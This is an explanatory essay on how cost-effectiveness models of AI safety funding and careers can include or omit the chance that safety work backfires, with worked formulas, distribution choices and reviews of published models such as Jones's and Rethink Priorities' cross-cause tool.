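# Backfire and capabilities spillover in cost-effectiveness models of AI safety work

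## What backfire means in an AI safety cost-effectiveness model

AI safety work is research, policy work and campaigning meant to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction. A cost-effectiveness model of that work estimates how much a given amount of money or number of working years reduces the risk. Funders can use such models to compare a safety grant with other grants, and individuals use them to choose between careers. Backfire means that the work makes a catastrophe more likely than it would have been if nobody had done the work. It is easy to build a model that excludes this possibility, and people seldom notice that excluding it is an assumption.

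### The usual calculation

Most of these models elaborate on one product:

value per dollar = (P × r × V) ÷ C

P is the probability of catastrophe without the work, r is the proportion of that probability the work removes, V is the value at stake (usually lives, or dollars standing in for lives) and C is the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that a $10 million research programme would remove one part in 100,000 of that chance. The probability of catastrophe then falls by 0.05 × 0.00001, or five in ten million. Multiplied by 8 billion, that comes to 4,000 lives at $2,500 each. The cost per life is this low only because V is so large.

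The estimate that a research programme will remove one part in 100,000 of the risk is an expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A modeller might think that the programme has a 10% chance of removing one part in 10,000 of the risk and a 90% chance of achieving nothing, which averages to one part in 100,000. This calculation counts every failure as zero. If the programme instead had an 85% chance of achieving nothing and a 5% chance of adding one part in 10,000 to the risk, the average would halve and the cost of saving a life would double to $5,000.

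The inputs are guesses too. A Monte Carlo model handles this by giving each uncertain input a range of values with probabilities attached. It picks one value for each input at random, computes the answer, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Each repetition is called a draw. The resulting spread of answers is an improvement on a single number, but it is limited by the ranges chosen for the inputs. If the range for r starts at zero, even ten million draws will never produce a negative r.

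Help and harm are both differences between the world with the work and the world without it. Nobody can observe the world without it, which is called the counterfactual baseline. In that world, another team may publish the same idea four months later, or another applicant may take the same job. Whatever would have happened anyway counts neither for the work nor against it. A safety team that publishes a technique just before a rival group would have discovered it has therefore done little harm if the technique makes AI systems more capable, and little good if it is a useful safeguard.

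### How harm drops out without anyone saying so

A one-sided model is one whose inputs allow the work to help or to do nothing, but never to harm. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, supplies a clear example, because he writes out every equation. In his model a representative person divides income between consumption and spending on safety, and faces a single extinction risk that falls due after about ten years. The risk depends on safety spending x like this (with the population set to one):

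δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever eliminate, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α using a more intuitive quantity, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove. In his baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ and ξ are both one half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

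The bounds on φ and ξ limit the results the model can produce. In the Monte Carlo version, Jones draws φ uniformly from 0 to 1 and ξ uniformly from 0 to 0.99. If either is zero, the curve is flat and spending has no effect. No permitted value makes the curve slope upward. Across 10 million draws, the best spending level averages 8.1% of GDP, and it is zero in 33.1% of draws. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, explains that the zero-spending draws are those in which the risk is negligible or the efforts are ineffective, so the 33.1% does not represent cases in which mitigation goes wrong.

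If φ is −0.1 and the other baseline inputs stay the same, spending 15.8% of GDP raises the risk from 1% to about 1.07%. Adding draws like this would hardly change the published results, because Jones finds the best spending level separately for each draw, and that level is zero whether spending is useless or harmful. But a real government has to pick one budget without knowing which draw is correct. If its spending turns out to be harmful rather than useless, it loses some lives as well as the money.

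One could defend the assumption for a whole society's budget, since a society spending 8% of GDP on a problem could presumably notice and stop some of the projects that were making it worse. The defence is much weaker for a single grant or career, where there may not be a range of projects from which to cut the harmful ones.

The second example is a calculator for a career choice. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) describes the calculator, which a first-year university student built to help choose between AI safety research and earning money to donate, and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It multiplies the probability of an AI catastrophe (0.75% by default) by the reduction in risk from one more researcher, a replaceability factor, and the number of people at stake. The risk reduction assumes that each doubling of all the research ever done cuts the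 risk by 5%, and a new graduate adds about 1.7 quality-adjusted years of research to a total of roughly 15,000. The replaceability factor is 30%, the share of the graduate's contribution that would be lost if someone else filled the post. The number of people at stake is about 90 billion, including future generations, discounted for other ways they might fail to exist.

By this calculation, the graduate would have to give an average of $5.1 million a year to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell to do as much good. Hazem chose inputs meant to be sceptical and presents the answer as a floor, which it would be if only the size of the benefit were uncertain. But every factor in the product is zero or more, so the result cannot be negative even if the career does net harm. The replaceability factor, for example, ranges from "someone equally good would have taken the job" to "nobody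 would have", which leaves out the applicant who displaces someone better.

The post lists what a reader would have to believe to reject AI safety as a career: that the risk is below 0.38%, that research removes less than 3% of it, that the graduate is highly replaceable, that humanity is fragile for other reasons, that an AI catastrophe would usually be recoverable, or that the reader could donate about $5 million a year. The list does not include the belief that the work might raise the risk. A member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group to which Hazem had attributed the 0.75%, later pointed out that the group's published figure was 25%. Hazem left the article as it stood and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. An error of more than thirtyfold in P is serious, but it affects only how good the career looks, because nothing in the calculator could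 make the career look harmful.

In the comments, Michael Dickens said the model's biggest omission was the possibility of net harm. He believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development, and suspects that work on today's models may also crowd out more important long-term work. Hazem replied that the idea was new to him and suggested giving a doubling of the field a 90% chance of lowering the risk by 10% and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%. Dickens was lukewarm, because adjusting the inputs mattered less to him than having a theory of why earlier safety work did harm and how the next person would avoid repeating it. He has a point, since an unexplained 10% chance of harm doesn't help anyone choose between projects, but including it is still better than implicitly assuming the chance is zero.

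Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in the same thread. He wrote that all the difficulty lies in making the sign of one's impact positive, and that ending up neutral is very hard because even worthless research draws attention away from something else. If he is right, the usual practice of counting failed projects as having no effect is wrong. He offers no estimate, and his claim is hard to reconcile with how much research in any field goes unread. Still, a modeller who assumes that failed projects have no effect ought to defend that assumption.

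Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (2022), an earlier career model, drew the same objection. Taylor originally argued that negative "unexpected" consequences were unlikely to outweigh the positive ones in expectation. A commenter pointed out that the word "unexpected" made this trivially true, and doubted that it would stay true without the word. Among other reasons, the commenter said that decision makers might gain a false sense of safety and that researchers might publish dangerous ideas because their careers reward publication. Taylor agreed that the point was important and rewrote the passage to say that unforeseen harms might outweigh the benefits, but would have to be very bad to outweigh "a non-trivial risk of extinction."

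This reply makes the wrong comparison. For the project to be harmful overall, the harm has to outweigh the project's own reduction of extinction risk rather than the total risk of extinction. In the invented example above, that reduction was five in ten million. If the harm is a higher chance of extinction, it is also multiplied by the same V. High stakes make a helpful project more valuable and a harmful one worse by the same factor, so we can't tell from the stakes whether a project helps or harms. Taylor added rows to the spreadsheet after another commenter complained that the table confused the average researcher with the marginal one, whereas the objection about harm led to a change in the wording.

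### What counts as backfire

Three other things resemble backfire closely enough that people mix them up with it.

A project may have no effect. If a paper goes unread or a bill fails in committee, the probability of catastrophe is the same as it would have been without the project. In the product above, r is then zero. Pessimists about safety research often have this outcome in mind, and a one-sided model can represent it.

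A project may also waste money, meaning that the same money would have done more good elsewhere. Many of the zero-spending draws in Jones are cases of waste. If the removable share φ is a fifth of its baseline value, the best level of spending is zero, because spending would still lower the risk, but too little to justify the money. Whether waste also counts as backfire depends on the baseline, so a modeller should say what the money and the people would otherwise have done. If an ineffective safety project uses money that would otherwise have bought malaria nets, global health suffers and the risk from AI stays the same. If the project takes money and researchers from a better safety project, the risk ends up higher than it would have been, which is backfire by the definition above, even though nobody did anything dangerous. Dickens's worry about crowding out and Yudkowsky's remark about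 attention both concern this kind of backfire.

A project backfires when its net effect is to raise risk. The most damaging mistake in the arithmetic is to confuse backfire with a partial harm. Suppose a new safety technique lowers the probability of catastrophe by six in ten million through better safeguards, but raises it by one in ten million because it also makes AI systems easier to sell. The technique has not backfired, because on balance it lowers the risk by five in ten million. If the modeller's estimate of the benefit already subtracts the commercial side effect, adding that effect again as a chance of backfire counts it twice. If the estimate covers only the safeguards, leaving out the side effect overstates the project's benefit.

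Backfire is also different from a negative expected value, because it is an outcome that happens in some draws and not in others. A project can have a substantial chance of backfiring and still be worth funding, while a project that will probably help may not be worth funding if the unlikely harm is large enough.

The simplest case needs four quantities. The no-effect probability q is the chance that the work doesn't change catastrophe risk. If the work does change the risk, s is the chance that the effect is good and 1 − s is the chance that it backfires. The benefit size b is the fall in the probability of catastrophe if the work helps, and the harm size h is the rise if it backfires. With q at 90% and s at 80%, the work helps in 8% of cases, backfires in 2% and does nothing in the rest. A one-sided model treats s as 100%, usually by leaving it out. A modeller can instead use a two-sided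 distribution, a single probability distribution for the effect that covers both negative and positive values.

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether the overall effect of the work is good or bad. It is then often useful to find the break-even value of an input, at which the expected effect is zero. If help and harm are equally large, the break-even value of s is one half. If harm is twice as large as help, it is two thirds.

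### How safety work might raise the risk

A probability of backfire needs some account of how the harm would come about. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, collects eight worries that the author takes seriously. Several of them are direct routes to a higher probability of catastrophe:

- Safety research can make AI systems more capable or bring them sooner. The part of a project's output that does this is its capabilities spillover. According to Schmied, people used to raise this worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers) and now raise it about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and about tests of what models can do.
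- Talent and money can flow to AI companies through the training programmes, grants and publicity that the safety community provides. Schmied notes that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Weak or misleading safety work can reassure people who ought to be worried. Companies can also use it to look responsible, a practice critics call safety-washing.
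- Campaigning can turn people against the cause. Policy work can also go wrong by producing bad regulation or by raising the risk of conflict between great powers.

A modeller should add two more ways safety work can backfire that the list does not single out. Developers may take more risk once they have better safeguards, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster, which could cancel some or all of the safety gain. Safety testing can also cause accidents. For example, to test whether a model can break into computer systems, testers have to give it some means of trying, and the containment may fail.

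The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne turn a variant of the first of these into a general argument that certain safety measures have negative expected value. They assume that AI systems will fail sooner or later, that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and that safety measures let systems grow more powerful before they fail. On these assumptions, the measures make the eventual failure worse. The argument depends mostly on failure being inevitable. If safety work can also prevent failure altogether, that benefit must be weighed against the harm, and the expected value could be positive or negative.

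Some of the other items on the list are doubts about V and should be counted there. Schmied suggests that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, and that future AI systems may themselves matter morally, which would reduce the value of preventing human extinction and could make it wrong to control those systems. These concerns could make a project bad even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe as intended, so counting them as backfire would confuse whether a project lowers that probability with how valuable lowering it is. The same applies to a suggestion by a commenter, Jamie Harris, that future life might contain more bad than good.

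Schmied also left out some worries as unlikely to be major factors, and explained why in a footnote. One was that safety work slows down the more careful developers and lets the careless ones pull ahead. Schmied thinks this is "somewhat falsified" and out of fashion, because Anthropic has taken the lead and people worry less than they did a year or two ago about China overtaking the United States. This judgement depends on who was ahead in June 2026, so a modeller who relies on it will have to recheck it whenever the order changes. Another worry was that failed predictions of doom would make the field lose its credibility. Schmied doubts this because many safety researchers no longer make such confident predictions. A third was that stories about AI catastrophe end up in the training data and teach models to behave badly. Schmied's reason for leaving this out is that later stages of training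 push hard in the other direction.

The commenters mostly wanted a longer list. One of them, titotal, added that people persuaded of AI's dangers might resort to violence, and that attention to AI might leave some other threat neglected. Schmied doubted that these were major worries. Geoffrey Miller considered safety-washing the most significant item, and accused companies such as Anthropic of hiring idealistic young people for safety work that amounts to little more than public relations. Anthony DiGiovanni objected to the method of weighing up known effects. He argued that the effects people have thought of so far are a tiny and biased sample of all the effects there are, so a favourable balance among them is weak evidence about the total. He was discussing very exotic considerations, but his objection applies equally to ordinary ones. Schmied did not accept it, but granted that a proper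 answer would take some time to set out.

No item on the list has a probability or a size attached. For the field as a whole, Schmied puts the chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far at perhaps 60%, but adds that this opinion could easily shift. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell whom Schmied quotes, expects the odds that his own work turns out well to be worse than 51 to 49, and does the work anyway. Neither figure would give a modeller the value of s for a particular grant, since a careful funder can choose projects that are better than the field's average. The figures also don't measure how large the harms are relative to the benefits. With Schmied's 60%, the expected effect is positive if the two are equally large and negative if the harms are twice as large.

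## Choosing how to represent harm in the model

A modeller can give backfire its own probability and size, use a single distribution for the effect that covers both benefit and harm, or estimate the benefit and each harm from their causes and then subtract the harms. All three methods can produce the same expected value with matching inputs, but they differ in what the modeller has to guess and which mistakes are easy to make.

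### A separate probability of backfire

With the no-effect probability q, the chance of a good effect s, the benefit size b and the harm size h, the calculation is:

expected risk reduction = (1 − q)[s·b − (1 − s)·h]

The bracketed term is the average effect of the work if it has any effect, and 1 − q is the probability that it does.

Suppose the invented $10 million programme would lower the probability of catastrophe by five in a million if it helped and raise it by the same amount if it backfired. With q at 90% and s at 80%, the bracket is four minus one, or three in a million, and the expected reduction is three in ten million. Across 8 billion people, that is 2,400 lives saved in expectation, at about $4,200 each. If q is 99% instead, the programme saves 240 lives, at about $42,000 each. But if s falls to 40%, the bracket is minus one in a million, and the programme causes 800 deaths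 in expectation when q is 90% and 80 when q is 99%.

So q changes the size of the result but not its sign, because 1 − q is positive unless the work is certain to do nothing. If one funder gives a project a 1% chance of mattering and another gives it 10%, they will disagree about how good or bad it is, but that difference alone won't make one of them estimate a net benefit and the other a net harm.

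The sign depends on the bracket, which is zero when

s·b = (1 − s)·h

Moving the terms in s to one side gives s·(b + h) = h, so the break-even value is

s = h/(b + h)

If the harm would be 0.3 times as large as the benefit, the work needs only a 23% chance of being good, given that it has an effect. If the two are equal it needs 50%, and if the harm would be five times as large it needs 83%. Only the ratio of h to b matters, which helps because people who have no idea how many millionths of risk a project removes may still have a view on whether its failures would be worse than its successes. By the same equation, the largest tolerable harm for a given s is b·s/(1 − s), so at s = 80% the harm can be up to four times the benefit.

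Both b and h have to be means, and they have to be in the same unit. The mean of a skewed quantity can be far above its typical value, so a modeller who enters the typical value can make the input much too small. A 10% rise in a 5% risk is half a percentage point, so a modeller who enters it as ten percentage points makes the harm twenty times too big.

Modellers can also easily change the benefit when they add the harm. Hazem's suggested fix to the career calculator assumes a 90% chance of a 10% cut and a 10% chance of a 10% rise. That gives an expected cut of 8%, compared with the 5% assumed in the original, so adding backfire would make the career look better.

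The claim that q never affects the sign also depends on failed projects being exactly neutral, which Yudkowsky denies. Suppose each project in the "no effect" group raises the risk by a small amount d, because it uses up attention. This lowers the expected reduction by a further q·d. In the example above, with q at 90%, failures are so common that the programme breaks even when d is only one fifteenth of b. A modeller who thinks unread papers do slight damage should include d, because a high q then counts against the project.

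Modellers also can't always set q and s independently. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a model that compares spending on global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. When a user complained that it gave a project costing over $8 billion only a 3% chance of success, a team member replied that a higher chance of having some impact, together with a lower chance of that impact being good, was plausible. Spending a few billion dollars would probably change things, whether or not in the intended way. A modeller who uses the value of s from a small grant for a very large one would miss this.

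### A single distribution with a negative side

A modeller may want one distribution to cover benefits and harms of many sizes. The lognormal, the usual choice for quantities that could vary a hundredfold, can't represent backfire. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity is normally distributed, so every draw is e raised to some power, which is always positive. Widening the distribution makes very small and very large benefits more likely, but it still assigns no probability to harm.

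Modellers can end up with a lognormal without choosing one. Squiggle is a programming language for making estimates with probability distributions. According to an older edition of the *Squiggle Functions Reference*, joining two numbers with "to" creates a lognormal with 90% of its probability between them. Someone who enters the value of a grant as "1 to 10" has therefore ruled out harm. Peter Wildeford's *squigglepy* (2022), a Python library with similar functions, at least returns an error if the user tries to define a lognormal with a zero or negative value.

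In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to judge the value of nine large Open Philanthropy grants, partly by comparing them in pairs. He combined the comparisons using the geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root. He had not considered that some estimates might be negative, and when they were, they "wrought havoc" on the totals. The geometric mean of 4 and −9, for example, would be the square root of −36, which is not a real number. At least some of his participants thought grants could backfire, and his method could not handle the negative estimates they gave.

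After an hour's discussion, the participants gave new estimates on a scale that divided roughly 100 units of value among the grants. For one grant, five of the six researchers gave intervals entirely above zero, and the sixth gave an interval from −16 to 54. If the sixth researcher had a normal distribution in mind, its mean was 19 and its standard deviation about 21. This implies a 19% chance that the grant did harm, an average harm of about 12 units if it did, and an average benefit of about 26 if it didn't. The researcher may not have believed any of those three figures separately, but they all follow from fitting a normal distribution to the interval.

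The main weakness of the normal distribution is that the chance of harm and the size of harm move together, because the modeller can adjust only the mean and standard deviation. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance of harm is 31%, and the average harm when the project does harm is 0.64. If a modeller thinks 31% is too high and narrows the curve around the same mean until the chance is 5%, the average harm also falls, to 0.13. And whenever the mean is positive, the average harm is smaller than the average benefit. A normal therefore can't describe a project that usually helps a little but occasionally does much more harm, such as a campaign that will probably win a modest rule but might turn a whole party against regulation.

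One alternative is to shift a lognormal distribution to the left by subtracting a fixed offset. *Log-normal distribution*, a page in the manual for the modelling software Analytica, describes using this method to fit data that contain negative numbers. For a safety project, the offset would be a harm that occurs in every draw, such as taking attention from other work. This suits small, certain harms but not rare, severe ones, because no draw can show a loss larger than the offset.

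The difference of two lognormals is more flexible. The modeller gives the benefit and the harm separate lognormals, draws from both and subtracts the harm from the benefit. If the benefit has a 90% interval of 1 to 10 and the harm, drawn independently, has one of 0.1 to 10, the harm exceeds the benefit in 23% of draws and the average net effect is 1.4. If the top of the harm interval rises from 10 to 30, the project still helps in 63% of draws, but the average net effect falls to −3.7. This is because the mean harm nearly triples, to 7.8, although the median harm rises only from 1 to 1.7. The expected value therefore depends heavily on the upper end of the harm range, which is usually the number people know least about.

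A draw from a mixture comes from one of several distributions, chosen at random with set probabilities. The invented programme can be modelled as a mixture with a 90% chance of exactly zero, an 8% chance of a draw from a lognormal, and a 2% chance of a draw from another lognormal with its sign reversed. Benefits and harms then vary in size instead of being fixed at b and h. The break-even formula still applies if b and h are the means of the two lognormals. This model can be built in Squigglepy, which supports mixtures, distributions with extra weight at zero, and negation of whole distributions.

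A mixture is usually the best of these choices because the modeller can make harm rare and severe, or common and slight, without changing the benefit. A normal distribution needs only two numbers. It is reasonable when the effect is the sum of many small influences in both directions, but hard to defend when one or two identifiable things could go wrong. Rethink Priorities, describing its model in 2023, warned that when people are truly ignorant it is hard to know where to set a distribution's boundaries, and that a somewhat arbitrary curve can give the false impression that it has captured their ignorance. This warning applies equally to mixtures.

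### Removing the negative draws

A modeller can choose a two-sided distribution and still end up excluding harm. Suppose the effect is normal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, in whatever unit the model uses for risk reduction. About 31% of the draws are negative. A modeller who thinks of the input as "the benefit" might mistake these for an artefact of the normal distribution and get rid of them.

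Cook (2020), in *Truncated distributions vs clipped distributions*, separates the two ways of doing this. Clipping sets each value that falls outside the permitted range to the nearest boundary, which piles up draws at that point. Truncating throws the value away and draws again until one lands inside the range. Both inflate the mean, by different amounts:

| Treatment of negative draws | Result if the true mean is 0.5 | Result if the true mean is −0.5 |
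|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Set them to zero (clip) | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Discard and redraw (truncate) | 1.01 | 0.64 |

Clipping amounts to assuming that a project that would have backfired does nothing instead. This is the usual assumption in a one-sided model, and here it adds 40% to the estimate. Truncating is worse because it replaces each harmful draw with a helpful one, which doubles the estimate. The error is more serious in the right-hand column, where a project that does harm on average appears beneficial under either treatment. This would happen however negative the true mean was, because an average of numbers that are all zero or more can't be negative.

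Removing negative values is correct for quantities that cannot be negative. EpiX Analytics, in guidance for risk modellers, gives the example of sales volume, where a normal distribution can generate a negative number of sales. A reader of Cook's article suggested daily rainfall. In a model of safety work, the same applies to probabilities and to the size of the benefit, counted separately from any harm. But the net effect on the risk can be negative, so removing those values would discard results that could really happen.

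It can be hard to tell whether a software function clips or truncates, because its name does not guarantee what it does. Squigglepy has functions for clipping, and Sempere's Squiggle code uses functions with "truncate" in their names. A modeller can check a function by running it on the example above. The mean will be near 0.70 if the function clips and near 1.01 if it truncates.

### Benefits and harms as separate causal chains

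The methods so far take the chance of harm as an input, whereas a causal chain lets the modeller derive it. The modeller writes down the steps by which the work could help, estimates each one and multiplies the estimates together. They then do the same for every route to harm and subtract the harms from the benefit.

Suppose a safety technique lowers risk by six in ten million through better safeguards and raises it by one in ten million by making AI easier to sell. The modeller could split the benefit into a 10% chance that a developer adopts the technique and a fall in risk of six in a million if one does. The harm could be split into a 2% chance that the technique opens up a new market and a rise in risk of five in a million if it does. Anyone who doubts the net figure of five in ten million can then say which of the four numbers is wrong. A critic might also notice that a technique nobody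 adopts can't open up a market, so the harm should depend on the 10% chance of adoption. If the modeller gives only a value for s, readers can't check these assumptions.

In the same article, Sempere published a small chain of this sort for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group whose work at Oxford one of the nine grants had paid for. His quick version assumes a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) before 2030, a 30% chance that, if so, it is built in Britain, and a 90% chance that, if it is built there, the company DeepMind builds it. If all three happen, GovAI's work raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. The first three numbers multiply to about 3.2%, which is the chance that the work matters at all. The chain therefore gives a value for q of roughly 97%, based on claims that people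 can argue about.

Showing each step of the calculation also lets readers find two errors that a bare estimate of 0.52% would have hidden. Multiplying 3.2% by five percentage points gives a risk reduction of 0.16%, but Sempere reports 0.081% because he also multiplies by the 50% starting chance, which the shift from 50% to 55% already takes into account. He then replaces the single numbers with ranges and reports 0.52%, about six times his first answer. Those ranges actually give a mean of about 0.052%, a little below his first answer, probably because a decimal point slipped. Sempere called the estimate crude and built it to show a method.

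The chain also can't produce a negative result. Sempere limits every quantity to between 0 and 1. This is right for the three probabilities, but the last input is a difference between two probabilities, which can be negative. Removing the limit at zero wouldn't be enough to allow negative values, because he entered that input as a lognormal, which is always positive. To allow for backfire, he would have had to consider how GovAI might make DeepMind's success more dangerous, for instance by lending the company credibility it hadn't earned. Giving that step an 80% chance of helping and a 20% chance of doing equal harm would reduce the 0.16% to 0.10%.

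A model with more steps can apply the harm and the benefit to different steps. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a model, built in Analytica, that follows an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Catastrophe requires, among other things, that developers can build AI systems capable of strategic planning, that they have strong incentives to do so, that they deploy systems which seek power in unintended ways, and that people fail to stop those systems. The probability of catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of the steps. The model estimates the risk, not the effect of a project, but a modeller could estimate that effect by adjusting the steps the project changes. If safety research cut the probability of deploying a dangerous system by a relative 2% and raised the probability of strong incentives by a relative 1%, the risk would be 0.98 × 1.01 = 0.9898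 times what it was, a fall of about 1%. The benefit and the harm are both measured as changes in the probability of catastrophe, so the modeller doesn't have to convert between units.

Representing harm this way requires more inputs. The Analytica model has about 150 objects, and the experts whose estimates it uses disagree widely. Their median risk is 9.15%, but the risk exceeds 17% for about a tenth of them. If each additional harm needs two or three numbers this uncertain, the sum may be no more reliable than a direct guess at s.

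Chains also make it easy to count the same harm twice. The article on the Analytica model points out that nobody can weigh a position by counting the arguments for it, because the arguments nearly always share assumptions. Lists of harms have the same problem. "The technique makes AI easier to sell", "the technique attracts investment" and "the technique brings advanced AI sooner" may be successive steps of one route, in which case a modeller who subtracts all three counts the same harm three times. A modeller can check for this by asking whether each harm would remain if every other harm on the list were prevented. The opposite mistake is to write a detailed chain for the benefit but include only the most obvious route to harm, which overstates the benefit.

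Even a complete chain can start from the wrong baseline. *A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project* (BOTEC stands for back-of-the-envelope calculation) uses a chain to estimate how much sooner advanced AI would arrive because of one engineer's side project, a tool for automating some coding. The calculation relies on a figure for the average project. A commenter objected that the average might be misleading, since most of the acceleration probably comes from work at the research frontier, and a project away from the frontier could even slow progress by distracting people. The author agreed that this was plausible and added that the side project could be a net positive if the engineer would otherwise have taken a job at a leading AI company. Later steps in the chain could not have corrected for this, because the sign of the effect depends on what the engineer would have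 done instead.

### Discounting every draw or drawing the outcome

A Monte Carlo model has to represent a chance of failure or harm in its draws. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a project with a 30% chance of failing. The modeller can reduce the value in every draw by 30%, or keep the full value and randomly decide in each draw whether the project succeeds. If success is worth 100, the first method gives 70 in every draw. The second gives 100 in about 70% of draws and zero in the rest, which also averages about 70.

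Discounting and drawing the outcome at random give the same mean, but random draws have a wider spread, and the difference is larger when the model includes backfire. For the invented programme, discounting gives a reduction of 0.3 in a million in every draw. Drawing the outcome at random gives zero in 90% of draws, a reduction of five in a million in 8% and a rise of five in a million in 2%. The average reduction is still 0.3 in a million, but the standard deviation is now about 1.6 in a million, five times the mean. A chart of the discounted results would show no harmful outcomes, even though the possibility of harm has lowered every value on it.

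Rethink Priorities draws the outcomes at random. If the critical events in a draw go well, the project has its full value, and if they don't, its value is zero or negative. The organisation wanted to see how likely the effort was to be wasted, because some of the decision rules it was studying penalise waste and harm more heavily than expected value does. The model also randomises whether a catastrophe happens at all, so in many draws the project makes no difference because humanity would have survived, or died out, either way. This is closer to what a funder would experience, but a stable average requires far more draws, and the organisation found that 150,000 were too few.

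For a funder who cares only about expected value, discounting is the better method because it gives the same answer with fewer draws. But the two methods are equivalent only when the rest of the model adds things up or multiplies them by quantities that don't depend on the outcome. The equivalence fails if the model chooses the best budget separately in each draw, as Jones's does, or if it computes dollars per life saved in each draw. In the second case, nine tenths of the draws would divide by zero, and the harmful ones would give a negative cost per life, which would make them look cost-effective. Computing lives per dollar avoids this division problem, as does averaging the costs and the lives separately and dividing at the end. Rethink Priorities reports the years of healthy life gained per $1,000, so a project that backfires has a negative score.

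*A Model-based Approach* separates uncertainty about whether a catastrophe will happen from disagreement among experts about how probable it is. The same separation works for backfire, where the modeller may be uncertain about s itself. If half the experts put s at 95% and the other half at 65%, the average is 80%, and the expected value of a single grant is the same as if they had all said 80%. The disagreement matters when somebody could find out which half is right before making the grant, or when the same s applies to many grants.

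### Matching the form to the decision

For a single small grant, a separate probability of backfire is usually enough. The funder needs s and the ratio of h to b to find the sign, and q and b to find the size. A causal chain requires a clear account of how the money leads to impact, and Sempere, whose experiment took 2.6 to 4.9 person-hours per grant, doubted that such an account was worth producing for every small grant. For a large grant, or one where somebody has named a specific way it could go wrong, a causal chain is worth the time. It may also be worth using two methods and comparing the answers. When Sempere's participants estimated the same grant by pairwise comparison and then by a hierarchy of reference grants, a participant's two 90% intervals often did not overlap, so a funder who had seen only one would have trusted it too much.

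A model of a portfolio should use a mixture and draw outcomes at random, so that the funder can see how often the grants as a group do harm. In a discussion of *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, the author estimated that around 2,000 people work on AI safety and expected some of their work to be net negative, but noted that everyone seems to disagree about whose. If grants backfire for unrelated reasons, funding many of them makes net harm less likely. A hundred equal grants, each with an 80% chance of helping and a 20% chance of doing equal harm, would almost never do net harm. If they would all backfire for the same reason, for example because publishing safety research mostly speeds up AI, the portfolio has the same 20% chance of harm as a single grant. In that case, the model should draw once, for the whole portfolio, whether the shared reason applies.

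When a model compares causes, treating harm the same way in each matters more than which method it uses. The most practical method is a separate probability of harm with random outcomes. A modeller can apply it to a malaria charity or a farm-animal campaign as easily as to AI research, and a funder who dislikes risk can compare the spread of outcomes. By default, Rethink Priorities gives AI projects a considerable chance of raising the risk, while its figures for global health are distributions around outside estimates such as GiveWell's. That difference may be justified, since charities that distribute bed nets have a record to examine. But a modeller who includes backfire for one cause and not another should be able to explain why, or the ranking will partly reflect which causes were checked for harm.

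## How Rethink Priorities' cross-cause tools encode backfire

Rethink Priorities has built two tools that compare AI safety with other causes. The Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model (CCM), released in 2023, lets anyone change the chance and size of a backfire. In the model behind its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, each fund's estimate already includes the harm, and users can choose only how much weight to give it.

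### The inputs of the 2023 model

The CCM is a web tool in which users set a range for each input or accept the default, and the tool makes 150,000 draws. For projects meant to prevent extinction, Rethink Priorities assumes that the work can lower or raise the risk for a few decades but not permanently. In most draws the project makes no difference. In a few draws it prevents an extinction, and the model credits it with the years of human life that follow, by default for up to a thousand years. In a few others it causes an extinction, and the model counts the lost years against it.

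In its write-up, the organisation called the default chance of backfire for AI "nontrivial" without giving a figure. The numbers people quote come from users who copied them out of the tool. For an "AI misalignment megaproject" costing roughly $8 billion to $28 billion, they recorded these defaults:

- The project has a 97.3% chance of no effect (q).
- If it has an effect, the effect is good with a probability of 70% (s) and bad with a probability of 30%.
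- A backfire raises the risk by 30% as much as a success would lower it (h = 0.3b).

Users' comments agree on the 97.3% and the 70%, and a member of the team defended the resulting chance of success without disputing either number. The size of the harm rests on one user's reading, so it is the least certain of the three. Putting the defaults into the formula for a separate probability of backfire gives:

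expected risk reduction = 0.027 × (0.70 − 0.30 × 0.30) × b = 0.0165b

If the harmful cases had no effect, the result would be 0.0189b, so backfire lowers it by 13%. A modeller who hadn't considered backfire would probably have counted every effect as a success and got 0.027b. The result with backfire is 39% lower than that.

Almost a third of the project's effects are harmful, but they reduce its expected effect by only 13% because the model assumes the harm is mild. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the reduction would be 43%. If the harm were more than 2.33 times the benefit, the expected effect would be negative.

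The user who recorded the 30% warned that it means 30% of the reduction a success would have brought, not 30% of the total risk of extinction. This mistake is easy to make and would reverse the answer. Suppose a success cuts the risk by 2%. On the correct reading, a backfire raises the risk by 0.6%. On the wrong reading, it raises the risk by 30%, which is 15 times the benefit of a success, and the project would need a 94% chance of being good to break even.

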